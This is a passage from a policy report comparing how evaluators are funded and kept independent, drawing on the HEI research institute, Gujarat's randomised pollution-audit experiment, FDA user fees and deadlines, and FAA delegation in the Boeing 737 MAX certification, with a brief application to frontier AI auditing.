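The gap accounts for only about half of the fall in the core grant. Nine months of funding at the previous year's rate would have brought in about $3.2 million, a million more than HEI received. Total income held up because HEI recorded much more money from EPA contracts for an energy research programme that mainly studies pollution from oil and gas wells. That increase is less certain than the fall in the core grant, because ProcurementExpress' *Audit 379806*, a copy of HEI's federal audit record, lists only $1.9 million of federal awards spent in the year, all from the old research office's programme.

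Other recipients of EPA research money fared worse. In 2025 the agency cancelled grants to University of California researchers, saying their work no longer matched its priorities. After researchers sued, a judge ordered the agency to reinstate the grants that June. In September 2026 it agreed to restore about $19 million for 24 projects permanently, subject to the court's approval, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wildfire and water research grants saved* (2026). The EPA renewed HEI's funding even though one of the researchers who sued, Neeta Thakur, served on HEI's research committee in 2025. HEI's partnership with carmakers may have protected it, since a government that wants to help the car industry has some reason to keep a body the industry helps pay for. But HEI's old grant had run its full term, so the EPA never had to decide whether to cancel it.

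Congress also protected the agency's own budget. According to figures from the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the President requested about $4.1 billion for the EPA in fiscal year 2026, and Congress provided more than twice that. The law took effect in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026). HEI's grant was less exposed to that dispute than a yearly payment would have been, because the EPA had committed the full $15 million in September 2025, though the California cases show that such a commitment can still end up in court.

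So far, having two funders has made HEI more durable. The EPA's core grant fell by almost half in one year, but the companies kept paying, although a strict matching rule would have let them cut their share too. HEI carried on, and in September 2026 it was preparing for its 2027 summer fellowships. But it would struggle to absorb another shock. It ran deficits totalling $4.7 million over two years, and its unrestricted reserves in June 2025 would have covered about seven weeks of spending.

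The cut has done more damage to the balance between the funders. If all the industry money in the accounts went to core research, the EPA's share of core funding fell from 45% to 30% in a year. The new grant would raise it to about 36% if the companies' payments stay the same, still well short of the half that was supposed to make HEI's findings acceptable to both sides.

HEI's two sources of money, the EPA and carmakers, are also not fully independent of each other. Carmakers agreed to fund HEI when the law required them to test their emissions and the EPA was ready to act on the evidence. If the agency loses interest in that evidence, the companies may see less reason to keep paying for it.

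## Factory pollution: auditors paid from a central pool in Gujarat

Unlike HEI's researchers, most auditors have to pass or fail a particular company, and that company usually chose them and pays their fee. This client-pays model gives auditors a reason to please the client. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured the damage the model did among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat and tested a replacement in a randomised experiment.

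### The client-pays problem

Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron and also sold it consulting services, so it had two sources of income to lose if it objected to the accounts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The following year Congress restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, and set up a non-profit body to oversee auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly. Congress did not require this, and companies continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

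Consulting made Andersen's conflict of interest worse, but the audit fee itself can create one. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

Concern for their reputation can also give auditors a reason to be honest, since a client who has to convince a sceptical bank has no use for a lenient auditor. There was some evidence in Gujarat that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But this protects the public only if the report's reader cares whether it is true, and the regulator that received the reports in Gujarat had largely given up on them.

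### Audits below cost

In 1995 farmers took Gujarat's government to court for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the state's High Court ordered the plants most likely to pollute to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator, oversaw about 20,000 plants and had too few staff to inspect them all.

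Auditors were supposed to visit each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney smoke, and report to the plant and the board. The rules included some safeguards against conflicts of interest. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

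But the plant still picked the auditor and paid the bill. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time). A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the experiment, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The board didn't trust the reports and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board never followed them up.

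### The experiment

The researchers worked with the board on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, during 2009 and 2010. They chose 233 plants at random for a new kind of audit and left the other 240 under the old system. The new audits differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
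- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The money in the pool was raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether plants would pay into such a pool.

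Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. This let the researchers compare reports with repeat measurements in both groups. About six months after the last audit visits, they measured pollution at 408 of the plants, whether or not the plants had filed an audit.

### More honest reports and less pollution

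Auditors hired by the plants reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, while repeat measurements found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The auditors even overstated the pollution from some very clean plants, probably because inventing a figure just inside the limit was cheaper than taking a real measurement.

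The results in the table are for all pollutants together unless labeled air or water. Pollution is reported in standard deviations, which measure how widely readings vary.

| Outcome | Level under the old system | Change under the new system | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | down 23.4 points | 3.9 |
| Average pollution | 0.08 | down 0.21 | 0.10 |
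| Water pollution only | 0.11 | down 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Air pollution only | 0.02 | down 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Readings truly within the limit | 57.3% | up 2.7 points | 2.7 |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The 95% range for the fall is roughly 16 to 31 percentage points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison, but the fall was still 19 points after the researchers adjusted for this.

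Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. The new system therefore didn't succeed just by attracting more honest firms.

The fall in pollution is less certain. Its 95% range runs from about 0.02 to 0.4 standard deviations, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the overall fall at 28%. Part of the estimated fall depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.06. They argue against the cap because those plants had a record of breaking the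 limits and the high readings were probably real.

The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution most, but few plants moved from above the limit to below it. The board's penalties probably explain this. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half faced a closure warning or disconnection from their utilities in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. Honest audits changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. Similarly, INPO's accurate warnings about Peach Bottom didn't lead to the reactors being closed.

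Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive, partly because they counted only the equipment plants bought to reduce pollution and not the cost of running it.

### When a false pass pays

Suppose an auditor finds that a plant is over the limit. Passing it anyway pays if:

chance of losing the client × value of future work > chance of detection × penalty

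An example with invented numbers shows how the reforms affect each side. An honest report carries a 50% chance of losing a client whose future work is worth 60,000 rupees in profit. A false pass has a 2% chance of being discovered, and the penalty is losing a certificate worth 500,000 rupees. Repeat checks raise that chance to 20%.

| Arrangement | Expected loss from honesty | Expected penalty for a false pass | Does a false pass pay? |
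|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 50% × 60,000 = 30,000 | 2% × 500,000 = 10,000 | Yes |
| Pool pays, but plant still chooses | 50% × 60,000 = 30,000 | 2% × 500,000 = 10,000 | Yes |
| Pool pays and auditor is assigned at random | 0% × 60,000 = 0 | 2% × 500,000 = 10,000 | No |
| Plant chooses and pays, with repeat checks | 50% × 60,000 = 30,000 | 20% × 500,000 = 100,000 | No |
| Pool, random assignment and repeat checks | 0% × 60,000 = 0 | 20% × 500,000 = 100,000 | No |

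Paying auditors from a central pool does not help if plants can still choose their auditors, because a strict auditor still loses the next job. Under random assignment, an auditor's strictness no longer affects who gets that job. The pool is still useful because a plant that pays its assigned auditor directly could haggle over the fee or withhold it until it has seen the report.

Random assignment also needs repeat checks because the plant can still bribe its assigned auditor. If it offers 15,000 rupees for a pass, the bribe exceeds the expected penalty of 10,000, and the auditor again profits from a false pass. With repeat checks, the plant would have to offer more than 100,000 rupees.

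In the table, repeat checks appear to be enough on their own only because the penalty always follows detection. If the regulator withdrew the certificate in one out of ten detected cases, the expected penalty would fall from 100,000 rupees to 10,000, and an auditor chosen by the plant would be better off lying. Duflo and colleagues expect repeat checks to be weak without random assignment, because plants would still seek out auditors known for leniency.

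The formula leaves out the cost of doing the work. The researchers estimated that proper measurements would cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the new system raised the average fee by only 21,000. An auditor who had a guaranteed fee and did not fear a repeat check could earn more by inventing the readings than by taking them.

### How much the pool contributed

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, and 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from paying auditors from a central pool, or whether a pooled fund would make evaluators honest on its own.

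There is some evidence for two of the other parts, accuracy pay and repeat checks. When accuracy pay began in the second year, auditors' readings at the assigned plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group (standard error 0.09), which suggests that they had still been understating pollution. The researchers hadn't randomised this change, so something else happening at the same time could explain the rise. They also found tentative signs that, after a recent repeat check at one of the plants they audited, auditors reported more accurately at plants that had hired them. This suggests that repeat checks can improve client-paid audits too.

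The old system in Gujarat was also unusually bad. When auditors sell reports for less than the measurements cost, almost any serious reform could help a lot, but a better-run market might gain less. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

These limits matter for AI, where *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours auditors chosen by a regulator or paid from a central fund, and *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent. Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant and standard ways to measure them, so if an auditor and an engineering college sampled the same chimney ten days apart and got very different results, there was reason to suspect the auditor. Two competent teams could disagree about whether an AI model can help with a cyberattack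 because they gave it different tools or disagree about what the test should measure. A repeat check would then reveal the disagreement without showing that anyone had lied, and there would be no agreed standard of accuracy on which to base auditors' pay.

There are also too few frontier developers for an experiment like this one, and an evaluator may need months to learn how one of them works. For complex cases such as a large company's accounts, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year. That would suit AI as well, although a longer assignment gives the evaluator and developer more time to become friendly. Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer seems the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy, because it doesn't require agreement on how to measure risk.

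### What Gujarat and India kept

The board's leadership approved the reforms in 2012, but the board needed the High Court's consent and did not put them into effect until January 2015. Its software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditor nor the board's officials can influence the choice. The fee is fixed in advance, but accounts differ on how it reaches the auditor. J-PAL describes plants paying a fixed cost, while a summary of the researchers' grant on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes central payment for all audits.

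Gujarat left out the repeat measurements when it turned the experiment into policy. In 2019 3ie found that officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves instead of sending academics to check readings at the plants. A former official said the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. Random assignment still kept plants from choosing a lenient auditor, but the policy lacked the protection against auditors who never take the readings. Gujarat was still assigning auditors at random in April 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), but nobody seems to have measured whether the auditors kept reporting honestly.

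No one appears to have repeated the experiment elsewhere. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the model but changed nothing. They had no system of outside auditors to reform, and national rules required plants only to certify their own compliance. Three of the four economists and another colleague later tested an emissions market in Surat as a different remedy. The market relies on instruments installed at the plants, which send live readings to the regulator. J-PAL reports that particle emissions fell by 20% to 30% at the participating plants.

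In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national Environment Audit Rules, which require auditors to be assigned at random. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and another clause still refers to audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. The rules also make it professional misconduct for an auditor to disclose confidential information about a project without permission.

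The National Productivity Council, an autonomous body under the commerce ministry, will certify the auditors and monitor their work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *National Productivity Council To Act As Designated Agency For Environment Audit*. In January 2026 the environment ministry also allowed registered private auditors to visit plants and check that they comply with pollution rules. Hindustan Times' *Indian govt amends environmental guidelines to slash industrial red tape* reports that environmentalists fear private auditing could give industry free rein. The ministry says the audits will only supplement government inspections. If the guidelines let companies choose and pay the auditor for any of these audits, those auditors will have the same reason to please their clients as Gujarat's auditors had before 2015.

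## Medicines: company fees that pay for government review

Drug companies in the United States also pay into a common pool to have their products evaluated, but the evaluator is a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. The company runs the clinical trials and sends the results to the FDA, where doctors, chemists, statisticians and other specialists assess them. The agency may also inspect the factory.

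Taxpayers used to pay for all of this work, and the FDA had too few people to keep up. Its reviews averaged more than 29 months in 1992, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from the business lobby to the agency. Regulators abroad were the first to approve about 70% of new medicines. Slow reviews delayed companies' sales and patients' treatment, so both groups had a reason to want more reviewers.

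### Fees in return for deadlines

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 allowed the FDA to charge companies for reviewing their drugs. In return, the agency agreed to meet deadlines. It used the first fees to hire staff and clear its backlog of overdue applications, according to slides from the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act*.

The FDA's right to charge fees expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it six times. Before each renewal, the FDA and the drug industry negotiate the agency's goals for the next five years and write them into a commitment letter. Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024).

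The FDA now aims to decide on 90% of standard applications for drugs with a new active ingredient within ten months. For priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement in treating a serious condition, it aims for six months. Both periods start after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so a company waits about 12 months from the day it applies for a standard drug, or 8 for a priority drug.

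The FDA can meet the deadline by approving the application or by sending the company a letter that lists what is wrong with it. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, said in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind* that the fee buys timely reviews and more reviewers but not approval.

Reviews became much faster. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The Chamber says the median is now 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority ones, so a typical approval takes about as long as the deadline allows.

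### How the FDA sets and spends the fees

Each year the FDA uses a formula set by law to calculate how much it should raise, then sets the fees to match. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* gives the calculation for the year that ended in September 2025.

| Part of the target | Million dollars (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Base carried over from the previous year | 1,358.8 |
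| Inflation | 55.9 |
| Hiring and keeping specialist staff | 4.0 |
| Expected growth in the workload | 1.5 |
| New posts promised in the 2022 agreement | 14.2 |
| Topping up the reserve | 5.0 |
| Other costs of new programmes | 39.4 |
| Total | 1,478.7 |

A fifth of the total should come from application fees. In that year a company paid $4.3 million to submit an application with clinical data, and half as much for one that didn't need any. Small companies submitting their first drug could get a waiver, and most drugs for rare diseases were exempt. The other four fifths should come from an annual fee of just over $400,000 for each approved product.

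The annual fees make the FDA's income steadier. In 2024, application fees were 25% below the estimate, but annual fees were 6% above it, and the total missed its target by about 0.1%. The way the fees are calculated also weakens any financial motive to approve a drug. The FDA sets the target first and then divides it among the products, so one more approved drug mostly lowers the annual fee for the others.

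The fees go into a pool, so a company does not pay for its own reviewers. At first the FDA could spend them only on the work between receiving an application and deciding on it. Congress later allowed it to also spend them on advising companies during a drug's development and monitoring safety after approval. The FDA still can't use fees under the Act to review generic drugs, which have a separate fee, or to check advertisements once a drug is on sale.

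Company fees covered 7% of the drug-review programme's cost in 1993 and 77% ($1.36 billion of $1.76 billion) in 2025. The programme's staffing rose from 4,461 staff-years in 2021 to 5,153 in 2025, a total that includes inspectors, managers and support staff as well as drug reviewers. If fees paid for the same share of staff as of spending, they supported about 4,000 full-time posts in 2025.

### The minimum of public money

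Companies would gain little from paying fees if Congress cut the FDA's public funding by the same amount. The Act therefore lets the FDA collect and spend fees only under three conditions. Congress must specify the amount of fees in its annual budget law. It must also give the FDA as a whole at least as much public money for salaries and expenses as in 1997, adjusted for inflation. Finally, the FDA must spend at least as much public money on drug review as it did in 1997, also adjusted for inflation.

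For 2025 the third condition worked like this:

$147.96 million spent in 1997 × 1.9436 for inflation = $287.6 million

The FDA met the condition by spending $399.0 million of public money on drug review. If Congress cut the agency's overall funding below a separate minimum, the FDA would have to refund the fees. This discourages deep cuts, because the agency could lose more than a billion dollars in fees. The British and American AI evaluators are funded only by taxes, so lawmakers can cut their budgets without triggering a similar loss.

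But the minimum rises only with consumer prices, not with the number or complexity of applications, so by 2025 it came to only 16% of the cost of drug review. Without breaking the rule, the FDA could have cut its public spending on review by more than a quarter, and Congress could have cut the agency's overall funding for salaries and expenses by more than half. The rule prevents a collapse in public funding, but it allowed companies' share of the bill to grow elevenfold.

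It also directly protects only one part of the agency's work. GAO found in 2002 that the FDA had reduced staff for other activities, partly to meet the spending condition, while drug review grew.

In the latest negotiations, the FDA proposed replacing the 1997 figures in the law with their 2025 equivalents. According to FDA minutes, this would not change the effective minimum. A minimum set as a share of total spending would better preserve the balance between public and company money, but Congress would have to pay more whenever the industry agreed to higher fees.

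### Do deadlines make drugs less safe?

A reviewer who still has doubts as a deadline approaches may approve a drug that deserved another month of study. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn looked for signs of this. They found that after the Act took effect, approvals bunched in the weeks just before deadlines. They then compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times.

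| What happened after approval | Odds, compared with other drugs | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| The drug left the market for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| The drug received a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 times as high | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times as high | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The first two ranges are very wide because few drugs leave the market or receive such a warning. The third outcome is a weak measure of safety, since a company may drop a tablet size because it sells badly.

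FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that they could not reproduce the findings with the agency's own records. The researchers corrected the data and stood by their conclusion. In a 2012 paper, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before deadlines to more safety problems, and found signs that deadlines cut short discussion late in a review.

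Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, studied 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By 2017, 71 of them had left the market for safety reasons or prompted a new boxed warning or safety alert. These events were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved close to a deadline (95% range 1.19 to 3.05).

This result supports Carpenter's, but it doesn't prove that deadlines caused the harm. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so they are more likely to be near the deadline when the FDA approves them, and they might have more safety problems with or without deadlines. Downing and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest. If speed alone were dangerous, those drugs should have had more.

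Studies disagree on whether faster reviews make drugs less safe. Olson's *The Risk We Bear* (2008) linked faster reviews to more reports of serious side effects. Grabowski and Wang's *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (2008) found no significant link. GAO compared drugs approved in the eight years before and after the Act and found that the share withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 3.10% to 3.47%, a difference of about one drug.

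Faster access also saves lives when the drugs work. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* that the Act saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years. The gains are economic benefits converted into years of life, so they depend on assumptions about what people would pay for the drugs. The estimate of harm leaves out dangerous drugs that stayed on the market.

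On this evidence, the Act probably did more good than harm, even if deadlines made some approvals worse. It paid for more reviewers and also set deadlines for their reviews, but the gains from a larger staff don't depend on a rigid deadline for every drug.

Under the proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032, the FDA could extend the deadline once, by three months, after meeting the company to discuss problems found in a factory inspection, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). That would give the agency an alternative to refusing a drug that the company could soon make properly, but it would not help a reviewer who has doubts about the drug itself.

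### What one company cannot do and the industry can

A single drug company has little financial influence over the FDA. It can't take its application to a more lenient American regulator, and it pays when it applies, before it knows the decision. FDA reviewers therefore face less financial pressure than the auditors whom Gujarat's factories chose and paid.

The industry as a whole has far more influence, because it negotiates the goals by which Congress and the companies judge the agency. FDA's page on the coming eighth version of the Act, *PDUFA VIII*, lists 57 meetings with industry between early November 2025 and 8 January 2026, and three with patient groups, consumer advocates and other outsiders up to 9 January. The count somewhat exaggerates the gap, since much of the industry's time went on technical details in small groups. But FDA negotiated an agreement only with the industry and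 just consulted the other groups.

The industry also appears to have won a better deal on fees. The Trump administration wanted companies to run more early trials in the United States. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reports that a fee cut of about $2 million for trials in the United States replaced a proposed $10 million penalty for first trials overseas. This concession did not change the standard for approving a drug.

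A subtler risk is that the agreement rewards what companies care about most. Minutes of an April meeting (FDA, 2026) show that some patient and consumer groups worried that the emphasis on speed could overshadow safety. They also objected that the agreement had no measure of whether fees were producing faster, safer drugs for patients. Several criticised a plan for twice-yearly technical meetings on the FDA's system for monitoring drugs already on sale, because the meetings would be open to companies but not to independent researchers. The FDA answered that the agreement mostly refined existing practice and aimed for efficiency without lowering standards.

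These complaints don't show that the FDA approves bad drugs to please the industry. Companies also benefit from a regulator that doctors trust, and the agency publishes minutes of the negotiations, so outsiders can at least see what each side asked for. But a missed deadline appears in the FDA's next performance report, while a mistaken approval may take years to discover. Adding safety results to the goals would help correct that imbalance. The agency would need a fair way to measure them, though, because a new warning can also mean that its monitoring works.

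### The staff cuts of 2025

In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the agency but keep its drug reviewers and inspectors. The FDA's financial report on the months that followed is mixed.

| Staff-years spent on the drug-review programme | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main drug centre | 3,528 | 3,487 |
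| Centre for vaccines and other biological products | 999 | 1,095 |
| Inspections office | 169 | 139 |
| Headquarters | 288 | 411 |
| Medical devices centre | 17 | 21 |
| Total | 5,001 | 5,153 |

The total rose by 152, but 123 of that was at headquarters. The main drug centre, which does most of the reviewing, shrank slightly, and the inspections office lost almost a fifth of its staff time. These figures probably understate the departures, because they cover a year that was half over when the cuts began and count approved leave as time worked.

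Company fees can pay for reviewers, but they do not require the government to hire them. By the end of the year, the FDA's main drug centre had filled only one of the four reviewer posts that the workload part of the fee formula was meant to fund. Yet the agency spent less fee money than it collected, and its reserve grew from $297 million to $414 million.

The fees also could not keep the FDA's leaders in place. The head of the drug centre, George Tidmarsh, left in early November 2025. His successor, Richard Pazdur, was taking steps to retire within weeks of his appointment, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA floats user fee cuts for early-stage US trials*. The commissioner, Marty Makary, and the head of the biological products centre, Vinay Prasad, left in spring 2026. BioSpace reports that over two years the agency reversed guidance it had given on drugs for rare diseases, then changed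 some of it again after they left. A company that has designed a trial around the original guidance can lose far more from a reversal than it pays in fees.

In response, the proposed agreement promises public updates on hiring and on "restaffing" the programme. But Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, says that for the first time in thirty years, the new deal is shorter and cheaper than its predecessors and provides for less hiring.

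### The 2027 renewal

The FDA's authority to collect these fees expires on 30 September 2027. According to FDA (2026) minutes, the agency had finished negotiating with the industry by 20 May 2026. It published the proposed agreement in August, and the government must send the agreement to Congress by 15 January 2027.

The industry has strong reasons to support renewal, and the Chamber has urged Congress to act well before the deadline. The administration has been less enthusiastic about the fees in the past. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025) reported that the administration seemed to have dropped its reservations, but predicted that the White House or Congress would use the bill as leverage. Because the FDA depends so heavily on fees, Congress treats the renewal as a bill it must pass, which tempts politicians to attach other demands to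 it. The last renewal became law on 30 September 2022, the day the old authority expired.

In September 2025, the FDA's usable reserve was enough for about 11.5 weeks of fee-funded work, which could cover a short lapse in the fees. But the agency may start losing reviewers before the fees lapse. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's lobby, reports that the agency prepared layoff notices for thousands of drug reviewers as past expiry dates approached. An experienced reviewer who expects such a notice can look for a job at a drug company, and may be gone by the time Congress renews the fees.

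## Aircraft: certification by the manufacturer's own staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new American airliner before the manufacturer can sell it, much as the FDA must approve a new medicine. The FDA's reviewers work for the government, but the FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to decide on the agency's behalf whether an aircraft meets federal rules. Under this arrangement, known as delegation, the manufacturer pays much of the cost of evaluation through these employees' salaries.

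*FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a View from the Wing blog post, explains that an airliner needs three kinds of certificate. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the manufacturer's ability to build it, and an airworthiness certificate covers each finished aircraft. Manufacturer employees with delegated authority check much of the design and can issue the airworthiness certificates themselves.

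### Why the FAA delegates

The fullest account of how delegation worked at Boeing is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after two crashes of the 737 MAX. It is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA but presents the reasons for delegation fairly. The FAA has a limited staff, and a manufacturer's engineers know the product better than anyone in government. Delegation also saves time, since the manufacturer doesn't have to wait for a government engineer to check every routine part. The FAA has relied on it for more than fifty years, and regulators abroad use it too.

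The FAA meant to delegate well-understood and low-risk work and to keep new or safety-critical features for its own engineers. But by 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

### Boeing's delegated unit

Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers as designees, who worked for a manufacturer or as independent consultants and dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it started a programme to authorise whole organisations instead. Boeing could then appoint the members of its own certification unit with little FAA involvement, and it managed them as well as paying them. Members dealt with the FAA's experts through company managers and advisers, partly because the experts had been getting too many inquiries. One engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that designees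 used to expect to lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

The unit had about 1,500 members. The FAA office that oversaw them had 42 to 45 employees, including 23 or 24 engineers (counts differ). There were more than 60 members for each engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work. A review panel commissioned by the FAA, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with little airworthiness experience.

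In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX, about a third, to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the design, the agency had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%.

### How the FAA lost track of MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, which broke an FAA requirement, according to a House Transportation Committee (2020) fact sheet on a bill to reform certification. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019, the same sequence brought down an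 Ethiopian Airlines flight. All 346 people on the two aircraft died.

The FAA's poor understanding of MCAS began years earlier. In 2013 Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and a member of the delegated unit approved the plan. Boeing has since said that the employees decided only to keep the name MCAS, and some of the documents it gave the FAA did describe the software as new. But the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS in early briefings as a change to speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions, so FAA engineers did not look at it closely. The agency at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated that too.

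In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more control over the aircraft, but didn't update the certification plans or tell the FAA office that oversaw its certification unit. Only one of the three FAA offices involved knew about the redesign.

| FAA office | Role | Knowledge of the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Supervised the delegated unit | None until after the Lion Air crash |
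| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Managed pilot training requirements | None until after the Lion Air crash; it had let Boeing take MCAS out of the flight crew manual |
| Aircraft Certification Office | Provided test pilots | Knew because the redesign affected its flight tests, but did not tell the other two |

More government staff would not have solved this problem on their own, since the FAA's test pilots had the information and their colleagues didn't.

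Members of Boeing's unit had also noticed weaknesses. In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with MCAS, one member asked whether pilots could cope if it kept activating. Boeing made minor adjustments and decided there was "no real requirement violation". When another member asked how false sensor data would affect MCAS, colleagues largely dismissed the question. Several members knew that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the situation "catastrophic". None of them told the FAA. No rule required them to, and Boeing's procedures restricted what they could discuss directly with the agency.

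This record supports arguments both for using in-house evaluators and against relying on them. Boeing's employees asked about repeated activation and false sensor data before either had caused a death, and outsiders who knew the design less well might not have thought to ask. But the answers came from colleagues who wanted the aircraft certified.

Delegation was not the only cause. According to AVweb, the inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft models. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reported that this led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. FAA engineers working from the same guidance might also have missed the danger. The review panel, however, thought that engineers who knew the full details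 would probably have asked for a special study, which would probably have shown that MCAS could overpower the pilots' controls.

### Pressure on the people who check

Boeing surveyed its delegated staff in November 2016, at the height of work on certifying the MAX. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. More than 520 people, roughly a third of the unit, responded. Of these respondents, 39% reported undue pressure, and four fifths of that group had experienced it more than once. In their comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their duties to the FAA and their other work for Boeing.

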